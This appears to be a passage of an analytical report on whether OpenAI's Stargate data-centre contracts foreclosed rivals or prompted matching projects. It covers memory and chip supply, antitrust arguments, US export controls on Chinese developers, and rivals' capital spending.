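OpenAI also competes with other incumbents. Google owned more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and SpaceX has a larger site than Abilene. The entrant in Dixit's model stays out because it expects a low price, but customers currently want more AI than OpenAI can supply. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT Pro tier because it lacked the capacity to serve them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. A competitor with its own compute could sell to the customers OpenAI turned away.

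Dixit's model leaves out construction time, as the University of Ferrara's lecture slides on it, *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, point out. Allen, Faith and Kovenock add it to a model in which firms choose capacity and then compete on price, and find that it affects deterrence because neither firm can expand immediately after entry. A gigawatt data center takes at least a year to build, so a developer with spare capacity could cut prices long before a new competitor could expand. OpenAI has had no spare capacity to use this way.

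The advantage can even go to the entrant. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* studies a market where firms have fixed costs that they can avoid by leaving. An entrant that commits to a very large capacity can drive the incumbent out, and the incumbent may have to build less at the start to keep that from happening. Frontier developers have large avoidable costs, such as salaries and new training runs. A company as profitable as Google could afford this strategy more easily than OpenAI, which depends on outside investors.

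Preemption is most likely to affect developers that don't yet exist. An investor considering a new frontier developer has to ask whether the company could earn back several tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI's 18 contracted gigawatts all came into use. But the investor would have the same worry about Google's and Anthropic's plans, so it would be hard to show that Stargate alone caused a decision not to invest.

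### Advanced chips

Foreclosure doesn't depend on low prices for AI. If chips are scarce, a large customer can leave others without any simply by ordering first.

Smaller AI companies had trouble renting chips even before Stargate. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust agency, quotes internal documents from large cloud companies. In 2023 one of them wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. A complaint in another document was that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs at steep discounts, which encouraged "hoarding behavior". Developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips late that year. The cloud companies' preference for large customers with long contracts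 was enough to cause these problems, without any plan to harm smaller companies. OpenAI's Stargate contracts are among the largest and longest.

Nvidia could favor OpenAI, and its $30 billion stake in the company gives it some reason to. But at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only about 9% of all the AI compute ever sold. Nvidia would lose far more than it gained if favoring OpenAI drove its other large customers to chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. Those alternatives also limit the harm to rivals, because Google has its own chips and Anthropic uses both Google's and Amazon's.

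The clearest exclusive chip deal at a Stargate site harms Nvidia's competitors rather than OpenAI's. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for about half of the Ohio campus, which shuts out AMD and presumably also the chips that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. Losing a 4.25-gigawatt customer is a big setback for a chipmaker trying to compete with Nvidia. If the deal weakens those chipmakers, every AI developer, including OpenAI, could eventually pay more for chips.

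OpenAI's search for other suppliers could strain chip manufacturing. In September 2026 it said it was jointly researching and producing next-generation chips with Samsung. Hsiao (2026) reports in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* that Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips designed by other companies, was running out of capacity. OpenAI's orders could delay those of other customers. Such delays would do little harm to OpenAI's American rivals, because TSMC makes nearly all of the AI chips they use.

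### Memory and the Korean agreements

OpenAI seemed closer to cornering memory than any other input. AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, the memory that holds data while a computer is working. The most valuable kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Manufacturers measure output in wafers, the silicon discs they cut the chips from.

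On October 1, 2025, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's data centers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). OpenAI (2025) presented the agreements as part of Stargate after Altman and the heads of both Korean groups met South Korea's president. The chipmakers confirmed that OpenAI's demand could grow to 900,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware estimated that this would be about 40% of the world's DRAM output, based on capacity of roughly 2.07 million wafers a month.

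OpenAI could hardly have used that much memory. A gigawatt site holds about 256,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Even if each of them needed a whole wafer of memory, which is far too high because one wafer yields hundreds of memory chips, the wafers would be enough for:

- 900,000 wafers × 12 months = 10.8 million AI chips a year
- 10.8 million ÷ 256,000 ≈ 42 gigawatts a year

OpenAI has about 18 gigawatts under contract in the United States, with the last due in 2032. The 900,000 figure therefore makes more sense as a way to encourage the chipmakers to build more factories than as a forecast of what OpenAI would buy.

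The figure was a production target, not a binding order, according to *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026). A year later, OpenAI was still looking for memory. At the end of October 2026, Altman returned to South Korea, where he met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix. Samsung described his visit as a seminar on using AI in business. According to TechRadar, the executives included the head of Samsung's chip division, and Altman brought OpenAI's vice president of hardware. Neither Samsung nor SK announced a new supply agreement.

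By then there was a severe shortage. Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027. SK Hynix said its output through 2029 was effectively accounted for, though this included amounts it was still negotiating with customers. Its head of HBM sales said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. The research firm TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027. Jie explains that part of the increase comes from a shift to newer, more expensive memory, so the price of any one product should rise less.

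OpenAI has not turned the letters into firm orders for 900,000 wafers a month, so Samsung and SK Hynix can still sell to whoever offers the best terms. If it had, rivals would have had good reason to complain, because the two companies together had about 64% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and, by another estimate, 83% of HBM revenue. The letters may still have contributed to the shortage, because buyers who believed OpenAI had claimed 40% of the supply had a reason to order early. That effect is hard to separate from the growth in demand from all other AI data centers.

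Large companies are paying more for memory too. TechRadar reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment in a single quarter, partly because memory and storage prices rose. Microsoft can afford this, but a new developer that needs HBM before 2029 may find little left at any price, whether or not OpenAI was the buyer. The shortage therefore protects every company that already has a supply contract, and OpenAI's position seems less secure than the letters suggested.

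### Power, turbines and credit

Grid connections are local, so if OpenAI reserves a gigawatt near Milwaukee, it may delay other large users on the same network, but it doesn't affect a site in Indiana. OpenAI says that it, Oracle and SoftBank reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states before choosing the sites they announced in September 2025. Many of the proposed sites probably couldn't have supplied enough power, but with so many proposals, rivals seem to have had plenty of other sites to consider.

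The Stargate sites that generate their own power from gas compete with other buyers for turbines. Turbine manufacturers have long waiting lists, so each large order delays later customers. Abilene's 360 megawatts of turbines were a modest order. The gas plant planned for the Ohio campus would be more than 25 times as large. However, its developer had not yet contracted for it when SB Energy filed its prospectus, so it may not have delayed any other buyers.

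Ohio also comes closest to being a case of a rival losing out because of Stargate. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all spoke to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the site, but OpenAI got it. Press accounts do not say that the government refused any of the others or that the loss delayed their plans, and the site would not have given them any compute before 2028. To prove foreclosure, a rival would need more specific evidence, such as a supplier postponing its order to serve Stargate, and would have to show that it could not find a replacement in time.

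In several known cases, OpenAI itself couldn't get the computing power it wanted. It delayed a product launch in 2025 for lack of compute, and Microsoft took over capacity in Norway that OpenAI had wanted.

Credit is limited too, and banks may have less to lend to other data centers after arranging roughly $58 billion of loans for Stargate sites. This would mainly affect companies that depend on borrowing, since Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for much of their construction from profits. Anthropic's planned American site with Nscale, for instance, still lacks committed financing. Investors' worries about Oracle may have made that financing harder to get, but no lender has publicly cited them as a reason.

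OpenAI has tried more directly to influence where investors put their money. According to press reports in October 2024, it asked participants in its funding round not to invest in five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. The request evidently had limited effect, since MGX, which took part in that round, later invested in both xAI and Anthropic.

### The antitrust argument

On the day of the White House announcement, the consumer group Public Citizen said that Stargate raised "massive antitrust concerns" and would concentrate power in a few companies (*Concerns About New AI Joint Venture From OpenAI, Others*). Madhavi Singh, an antitrust researcher at Yale Law School, makes the most detailed version of this argument in *Stargate or StarGatekeepers?* Tully (2025) summarizes her paper and interviews her in *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build ‘Stargate’*.

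Singh divides the AI industry into infrastructure (chips and cloud services), models, and applications. She sees plenty of competition in models and applications but very little in infrastructure. By her figures, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 70% of the cloud services market, and Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the GPU market. Stargate concerns her because its partners include several of the few companies that could compete with one another in those markets.

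Singh applies two laws, one of which is the Clayton Act. It lets a court block a joint venture that is likely to reduce competition, even if it has done no harm yet. Her main example is Oracle, which used to put pressure on larger cloud companies by charging lower, simpler prices. If Oracle and Microsoft are partners, Oracle might start pricing the way Microsoft does. Microsoft might also give up developing chips that compete with Nvidia's and Arm's. Singh points out that the FTC opposed Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm in 2021 partly because each company might one day have entered the other's market, even though they didn't make the same products.

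The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Singh argues that Stargate "deprives the market of independent centers of decision-making", because Nvidia, Arm and Microsoft would otherwise decide separately which chips to design.

If suppliers stopped competing, compute would cost more for every developer, and the higher prices would hurt those with the least money most. This theory could be right even if OpenAI never denied Anthropic any chips.

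Singh's argument assumes a working joint venture, but the Stargate company has no known staff or data centers, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Arm were only ever its technology partners. Stargate is instead a set of separate contracts, mostly between suppliers and a customer. Courts usually weigh the harm such contracts do to competition against their benefits, and a plaintiff would need evidence that a particular contract did harm. Singh's predictions have not clearly come true either. Tully notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were still developing their own chips to escape Nvidia's prices. Singh replied that barriers to competition take time to build, and that companies may later find it more profitable to stay out of each other's markets.

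The FTC's staff report, published on January 17, 2025, four days before the White House event, gives a better idea of how contracts like these can affect competition. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but not Stargate, and it reaches no conclusion about whether anyone broke the law. The staff identified several risks, which apply to Stargate to different degrees.

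Exclusivity could shut out rivals in two ways. A cloud company that owns part of a developer may prefer not to supply that developer's rivals, and other cloud companies cannot win the business of a developer that must buy from one of their competitors. Oracle has no known stake in OpenAI comparable to Microsoft's, so it has less reason to turn away OpenAI's rivals. But OpenAI accounts for about 45% of what Oracle's customers have agreed to pay it, which may leave Oracle with little capacity for anyone else.

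The difficulty of switching suppliers is another concern. According to the FTC, OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and was apparently still moving them 17 months later. Changing chips can also be slow, because software written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run on Amazon's. Stargate has made switching easier for OpenAI by giving it several suppliers, but OpenAI's commitments to Oracle and Microsoft leave it little money to spend elsewhere.

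The staff also worried about confidential information. Cloud companies could learn about a developer's models, chip designs and sales, and use that information in competing products. One company wrote internally that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining models more quickly. This risk is smaller with Oracle, which doesn't develop frontier models, than with Microsoft, which does. Nvidia may learn a lot from OpenAI about future chips, but it also works with most of OpenAI's competitors, who would have reason to object if it passed anything on.

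FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part from the agency's report (Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Trump made Ferguson the agency's chairman days later. By November 2025 no regulator had challenged Stargate, according to Tully, and Singh thought federal support for the project made an investigation unlikely. A later administration could still open one, since American antitrust agencies can challenge a joint venture years after it forms.

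### The case for the defense

Stargate's defenders can argue that it gave OpenAI an alternative to Microsoft and made cloud services less concentrated, because Oracle owns much less AI compute than Microsoft does. CoreWeave has also gained business because OpenAI needed more suppliers.

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, defends AI partnerships in general. He concludes that partnerships between large technology companies and independent developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labor, in which the large companies supply money and computing infrastructure and the developers concentrate on models. On this view, regulators who restrict such partnerships in advance could leave independent developers unable to compete with Google, which has its own models, chips and data centers. OpenAI's failure to get loans for its own data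 centers supports Barnett's point, because it shows that even a leading developer needs partners.

Stargate is more likely to add to the world's compute in the long term than in the short term. Factories can make only a limited amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2027, so memory that goes to a Stargate site that year can't go to anyone else. Over five or ten years, large orders encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which benefits all their customers. The defense of Stargate is therefore weakest now, during the shortage. It is also stronger for cloud services than for chips, because a shift from Microsoft to Oracle doesn't reduce Nvidia's share when both companies buy mostly from Nvidia.

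### Chip controls on Chinese developers

The US government has restricted Chinese developers' access to computing power much more directly than any Stargate contract has restricted an American rival's. It has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although Chinese companies could get around this by renting chips in other countries over the internet.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to close this gap, effective November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions.

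According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to businesses based in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies. The same applies to customers from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that they will end up in China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

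A data center in Malaysia may need a license to receive Nvidia chips, and it needs one to use them for a large Chinese customer. An American developer can still rent chips there from an American cloud company that is exempt from the license requirement.

An American company that loses a site or a shipment to OpenAI can pay more or go to another supplier. A Chinese company can't get around US export controls that way, because they cover American chips wherever the data center is. Huawei doesn't yet make enough chips to fill the gap, though Chinese developers can keep using the chips they already have, including smuggled ones.

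It is too early to measure the effect of the remote access rule. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. Moonshot has an interest in making the restrictions sound harmful, and the government may grant some licenses. Still, the estimate links a specific loss of compute to slower progress at a named developer, and the case against Stargate lacks evidence of that kind.

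## Did Stargate cause rivals to build matching projects?

Stargate mostly did not cause rivals to build matching projects. Several of the largest rival projects began before Stargate was announced on January 21, 2025, and spending by the big technology companies was already growing about as fast as it did afterwards. No rival developer is known to have cited Stargate as its reason for building. The announcement probably affected how Meta presented its plans and may have made some of them larger. The clearest response came from the French president, who compared his country's program to Stargate.

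### Before and after January 21, 2025

xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis was running 100,000 chips by September 2024. That December the Greater Memphis Chamber, a local business group, said xAI planned to expand to at least a million. Amazon had announced its Indiana data centers in April 2024, and in December it presented Project Rainier, its program to build very large clusters of its own chips for Anthropic. On January 3, 2025, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the financial year ending that June.

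The table lists the main rival sites in order of their earliest known step. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, including its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and *AI data centers updates*. Costs marked "≈" are IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site (chip owner) | Earliest known step | Users | H100-equivalents running | Cost |
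|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Announced April 2024 | Anthropic | 818,000 | $39 billion so far |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Announced May 2024 | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 (May 2026) | ≈ $86 billion when complete |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (SpaceX) | Running by September 2024 | Anthropic | 280,000 | No estimate |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Announced December 2024 | Meta | 0 | $62 billion when complete |
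| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | Converted in early 2025 | Meta | 770,000 | ≈ $26 billion so far |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | February 2025 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | ≈ $47 billion so far |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Running by October 2025 | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | ≈ $24 billion so far |
| Lake Mariner, New York (Fluidstack) | Anthropic's plan announced November 2025 | Anthropic | 293,000 | $8 billion so far |

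New Carlisle, Fairwater Wisconsin, Colossus 1 and Hyperion all predate the White House event. Colossus 2 came a few weeks after it but fits the million-chip plan from the previous December. Fairwater Atlanta was running less than nine months after the event, which would be very fast for a project Microsoft had planned in response. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI as a user of both Fairwater sites, so they are poor examples of a rival matching OpenAI.

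Prometheus is the best candidate for a site that changed because of Stargate. Meta opened it as an ordinary data center in 2017 and repurposed it for frontier AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt (2026). The plan was to expand it from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Like Abilene, it has fallen behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to pass one gigawatt of whole-site capacity the following May, but a year later its 676 megawatts of IT power implied only about 0.8 to 0.95 gigawatts for the whole site.

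Google has spread its chips over more sites. Epoch AI's data from mid-2026 include 17, several of which had working AI chips before 2025. The largest expansion is at Goodnight, Texas, which is due to have about 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027. In February 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $75 billion of capital investments for that year, and by October it had raised the figure to at least $91 billion.

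The biggest new proposal is SpaceX's planned campus in Cochise County, Arizona. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), Musk named the campus Colossus 3 on November 27, 2026, and SpaceX has requested up to 6 gigawatts for it. The county was due to vote on December 9, and the state's attorney general had asked it to wait.

### Anthropic's contracts

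Anthropic has made commitments on the scale of Stargate, but most of them came at least nine months later:

- October 2025: up to a million of Google's own AI chips
- November 2025: $50 billion of data centers with the developer Fluidstack in Texas and New York, and $30 billion of Microsoft's Azure services
- April 2026: about 3.5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom between 2027 and 2031, and up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon for more than $100 billion over ten years
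- May to October 2026: up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives dates for several of these deals, and InterCapital gives the capacities in gigawatts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports the SpaceX total from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. In total, Anthropic has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than Stargate's original pledge, though some of the contracts run up to 20 years.

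Much of this money is owed regardless of demand. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

Anthropic has also begun to copy Stargate's structure. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases them for five years for $125.2 billion. In August 2026 the investment firms Macquarie and GIC agreed to fund and own new American sites for Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI has a similar arrangement with SB Energy. But Anthropic says it wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute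 and compete with it.

### Did any rival name Stargate as a reason?

The strongest suggestion that Stargate prompted a rival to build a matching project comes from an outside research firm, SemiAnalysis. It wrote in mid-2025 that Meta had been "planning a response for over a year" to OpenAI's Abilene site, and that Hyperion was meant to close the gap. Taken literally, this means Meta began planning by the middle of 2024. Meta could have been responding to the construction at Abilene, which began around then, or to press reports in March 2024 about Microsoft's $100 billion Stargate supercomputer, but not to the White House announcement, which came later.

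Hyperion's history suggests that Meta planned the data center before Stargate was announced. In the fall of 2024, the utility Entergy asked Louisiana regulators to approve 2,262 megawatts of new gas generation, mainly to supply the site. Workers began clearing land on December 20, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. On January 24, 2025, three days after the Stargate announcement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta was building a data center of more than 2 gigawatts, large enough to cover much of Manhattan. DatacenterDynamics identified it as the project Meta had announced in December.

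In the same post, Zuckerberg said Meta would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, up from $35 billion to $40 billion the year before. Large companies usually take months to set an annual budget, so Stargate, announced three days earlier, is unlikely to have had much effect on the total. It more plausibly affected the timing, since Zuckerberg published the figure five days before Meta's January 29 earnings report, when the company would normally have given it.

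Stargate may have had more influence on Hyperion six months later, when Zuckerberg named the site and said it could grow to 5 gigawatts. Sherwood News suggested that Meta had learned to brand its projects better because the "five-gigawatt" Stargate was getting all the attention. The 5-gigawatt figure has had little effect on construction so far. Epoch AI has found "no concrete evidence" that the Louisiana site alone will reach 5 gigawatts, and the new power stations there serve a load of 1.8 gigawatts. By December 2026 no chips were working at Hyperion, and the first phase is due at the start of 2028.

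Meta's later decisions show that it was watching OpenAI. In January 2026 it created a top-level organization called Meta Compute, and Fortune (2026) described a growing perception that the company was trying to catch up. Bloomberg Government's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported that three former leaders of OpenAI's Stargate work were joining Meta that April. These hires are good evidence that Meta wanted to learn how OpenAI did it, but they don't explain much about why Meta had decided to build in 2024.

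Anthropic (2025) gave reasons other than Stargate for its Fluidstack project: its research needs, its growing number of business customers and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Companies have reasons not to credit a competitor, so their public statements can't establish whether Stargate influenced them. Internal budget papers from late 2024 and early 2025 would be much better evidence, but none are public.

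### Did spending speed up after the announcement?

Within two weeks of the January 21 White House event, Meta and Alphabet had plans to invest more in 2025 than analysts had forecast, which could look like a reaction to Stargate. Analysts had expected about $50 billion from Meta and $58 billion from Alphabet. Meta's plan was 20–30% higher than forecast, and Alphabet's was 29% higher.

But analysts had been just as wrong a year earlier. According to Goldman Sachs, their forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that the largest technology companies would increase capital spending by about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. Stargate can't explain the 2024 error. In the same two weeks, the Chinese developer DeepSeek also released its cheaply trained R1 model, on January 20. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors thought AI might need fewer chips.

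Microsoft did not raise its $80 billion plan in those weeks. The investment bank TD Cowen reported in February and March 2025 that Microsoft had dropped or postponed some data center leases, largely because it had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI. The bank also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. If that is right, OpenAI's move away from Microsoft freed some data center capacity for its rivals.

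Growth over a longer period is a better test:

- Since GPT-4's release in March 2023, capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.
- In the second quarter of 2025, the first full quarter after the announcement, spending by large cloud and internet companies was 72% higher than a year earlier. Growth over the last four quarters, three of which began before the announcement, was also 72%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025).
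- In April 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to spend more than $700 billion that year, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That is an increase of at least 71%.

The last comparison is the best of the three because it leaves out Oracle, which spends partly on Stargate itself. None of the three shows growth speeding up after January 2025. The supply of chips did not jump either. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

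These figures rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. If the four companies' spending had grown 60% in 2025 without Stargate, instead of 70%, they would have spent about $24 billion less that year, which is nearly the cost of Abilene. A difference of that size would be easy to miss in data this rough. Analysts also kept predicting that growth would slow, and without competition from OpenAI it might have. Chip production was limited too, so rivals who wanted to match Stargate in 2025 may have increased prices and waiting times more than the amount they built.

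### Other explanations for the boom

Demand explains Anthropic's expansion better than Stargate does. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, $9 billion at the end of the year and more than $30 billion by April 2026, according to AllMind. The largest contracts followed that growth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so it would have had a commercial reason to buy more even if OpenAI had built nothing. It was also running short of compute. Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowance faster at peak hours, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026).

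Alphabet, which sells computing power to other companies, cited cloud demand when it raised its 2025 spending plan that July. Cloud demand explains less of Meta's spending, since Meta had no comparable cloud business.

Better models contributed to demand for computing power. From late 2024, developers released models that reason at length before answering, and later models that work on a task for hours, both of which need much more inference per request. Training compute was already growing about fivefold a year before Stargate was announced, so any company that wanted to stay at the frontier already needed far larger clusters.

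Credit allowed companies to build more but probably didn't start the boom. Interest rates in January 2025 were well above their level a few years earlier, and the largest companies were still paying for most of their data centers from profits. Borrowing grew later. In October 2025 Meta transferred 80% of its Hyperion campus to funds managed by Blue Owl, which also part-owns the Abilene buildings. The Hyperion venture expects to spend about $27 billion on buildings and infrastructure. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus* notes that Meta had announced the project long before Blue Owl became involved. According to The Next Web, Meta has since sold another $25 billion of bonds and is cutting 8,000 jobs, partly to offset its infrastructure costs.

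A race was also under way before January 2025. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, quoted in CIO Dive, dates the surge in spending to the launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Data Center Knowledge's *Zuckerberg Says Meta to Spend Up to $65B on AI* reports that Zuckerberg said in the summer of 2024 that Meta and its competitors might be spending too much, but that losing a few billion dollars was better than missing out. His reasoning assumed that rivals would build. OpenAI's products did much to start this race, so OpenAI may have caused a good deal of its rivals' building even though the Stargate announcement caused little of it.

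### France, the European Union and China

French President Emmanuel Macron gave the most explicit response. On February 9, 2025, the eve of an AI summit in Paris, he announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI and called it France's equivalent of Stargate. The UAE was to provide €30 billion to €50 billion of it. Investors had probably discussed some of these projects before Stargate's announcement in January, but Macron at least chose to add them up and present them as an answer to it.

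Two days later the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing sites with about 100,000 chips each. She compared them to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and said they would let researchers and smaller companies use computing power that only the largest companies could otherwise afford.

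Little of this was visible by mid-2026. The only European Union site in Epoch AI's data was a campus at Sines in Portugal, where Nscale was running about 32,000 H100-equivalents for Microsoft. Epoch AI covers the United States most thoroughly and may have missed smaller sites, but a site the size of Abilene would be hard to overlook. The largest French project, the 1.4-gigawatt campus planned by MGX, Mistral and their partners, was not due to open until 2028.

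The state-owned Bank of China promised in late January 2025 to provide a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support to AI companies over five years. A month later, the Chinese technology company Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The bank said it wanted to develop China's AI industry, and Alibaba said it was preparing for much more capable AI. The timing is equally consistent with a response to Stargate and a response to the excitement over DeepSeek.

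China had only three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centers in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year, roughly an eighth of what Abilene has now. A new site at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, opened in November with 48,000. These sites are probably small because Chinese companies can't legally buy the best American chips, not because the companies lack money.

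### Competitors that rent to each other

By May 2026 Anthropic was renting nearly all of Colossus 1, which had seemed, when xAI built it, to be the clearest case of a developer matching OpenAI with its own machines. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the rent is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which would come to about $45 billion, and also covers part of Colossus 2. Further deals raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October.

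SpaceX had spare capacity at Colossus 1 because the site didn't work well for its own models. The site had several generations of chips, and SpaceX had trouble with network delays between it and its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Anthropic had spent years developing software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which probably made the mix of chips at Colossus 1 easier to use.

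Google's rental deal with SpaceX runs until June 2029, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $100,000 a year for each chip. At Bernstein's October price, one of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips costs about $104,000, including its share of the rack ($7.52 million ÷ 72). Google's rent also covers the building, electricity and other equipment, but Google must be very short of compute to pay almost the price of a new chip every year.

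Renting out AI compute is now SpaceX's largest source of income. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the two companies provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine. Musk has warned that renting out compute may be more profitable than developing new AI.

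A large data center that one developer builds for itself can therefore end up serving another. Its chips can go to whichever company will pay the most, as they did when Microsoft took over capacity in Abilene and Norway. This weakens the idea that each rival has to build its own Stargate. Anthropic was forecast to catch up with OpenAI's power capacity by the end of 2026, mostly by renting. One company's attempt to match OpenAI can also end up strengthening a different rival.

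Companies that own computing capacity still have a great deal of power over those that rent it. Either side could end the May agreements with 90 days' notice, and Musk called the arrangement short-term and said SpaceX might take the capacity back. If it did, Anthropic would have three months to replace about 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 alone. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could likewise put their own needs first, and could learn about its business from the compute it orders. Renting also helps only companies that can pay on this scale. At Google's price, a start-up with $100 million could rent about 1,000 chips for a year.

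### Who could not keep up?

Universities had fallen behind long before Stargate. In 2024 Stanford's natural language processing group, one of the best known in the field, had 68 GPUs in total, according to the Washington Post. The obvious explanation is that no university's budget can cover a frontier training run.

Several start-ups also left the frontier in 2024:

- Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection in March. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before and planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips, so it could afford a good deal of compute. It had few paying customers.
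- Amazon hired the founders of Adept in June. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant spending a lot of its attention on raising money for its models.
- Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August, and the company stopped training its own large models. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that frontier training had become too expensive for even a very well-funded start-up.

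Adept and Character.AI said they stopped developing frontier models because of the cost, the largest part of which is compute. Inflection's reasons are less clear. All three stopped before the White House announcement, so Stargate can't have driven them out.

New companies kept trying to compete after Stargate. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion before releasing a product. At $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, $2 billion would build only 50 to 67 megawatts, about a twentieth of Abilene. Investors would still back a new developer, but not with nearly enough money to build a data center of that size. Such a company has to rent computing power, find a method that needs less of it, or join a larger company.

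xAI is the largest developer to lose its independence since Stargate. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Compute costs probably played a part, because xAI was making heavy losses and, as Huxiu notes, rental income later helped to cover them. But xAI was not short of chips. It had lost eight of its co-founders by mid-May, and the team that ran the main stage of training had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year. Its engineers had also accidentally deleted important training data. A shortage of experienced staff seems to have hurt xAI more than OpenAI's data centers did.

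## Does having the most compute keep a developer ahead?

Both hypotheses about Stargate's effect on rivals assume that more compute leads to better models, and that better models keep a developer at the frontier. The evidence only partly supports this. A developer with far less compute than the leader usually ends up months or years behind. But when developers have similar amounts, the one with the most compute often doesn't have the best model.

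### From compute to capability

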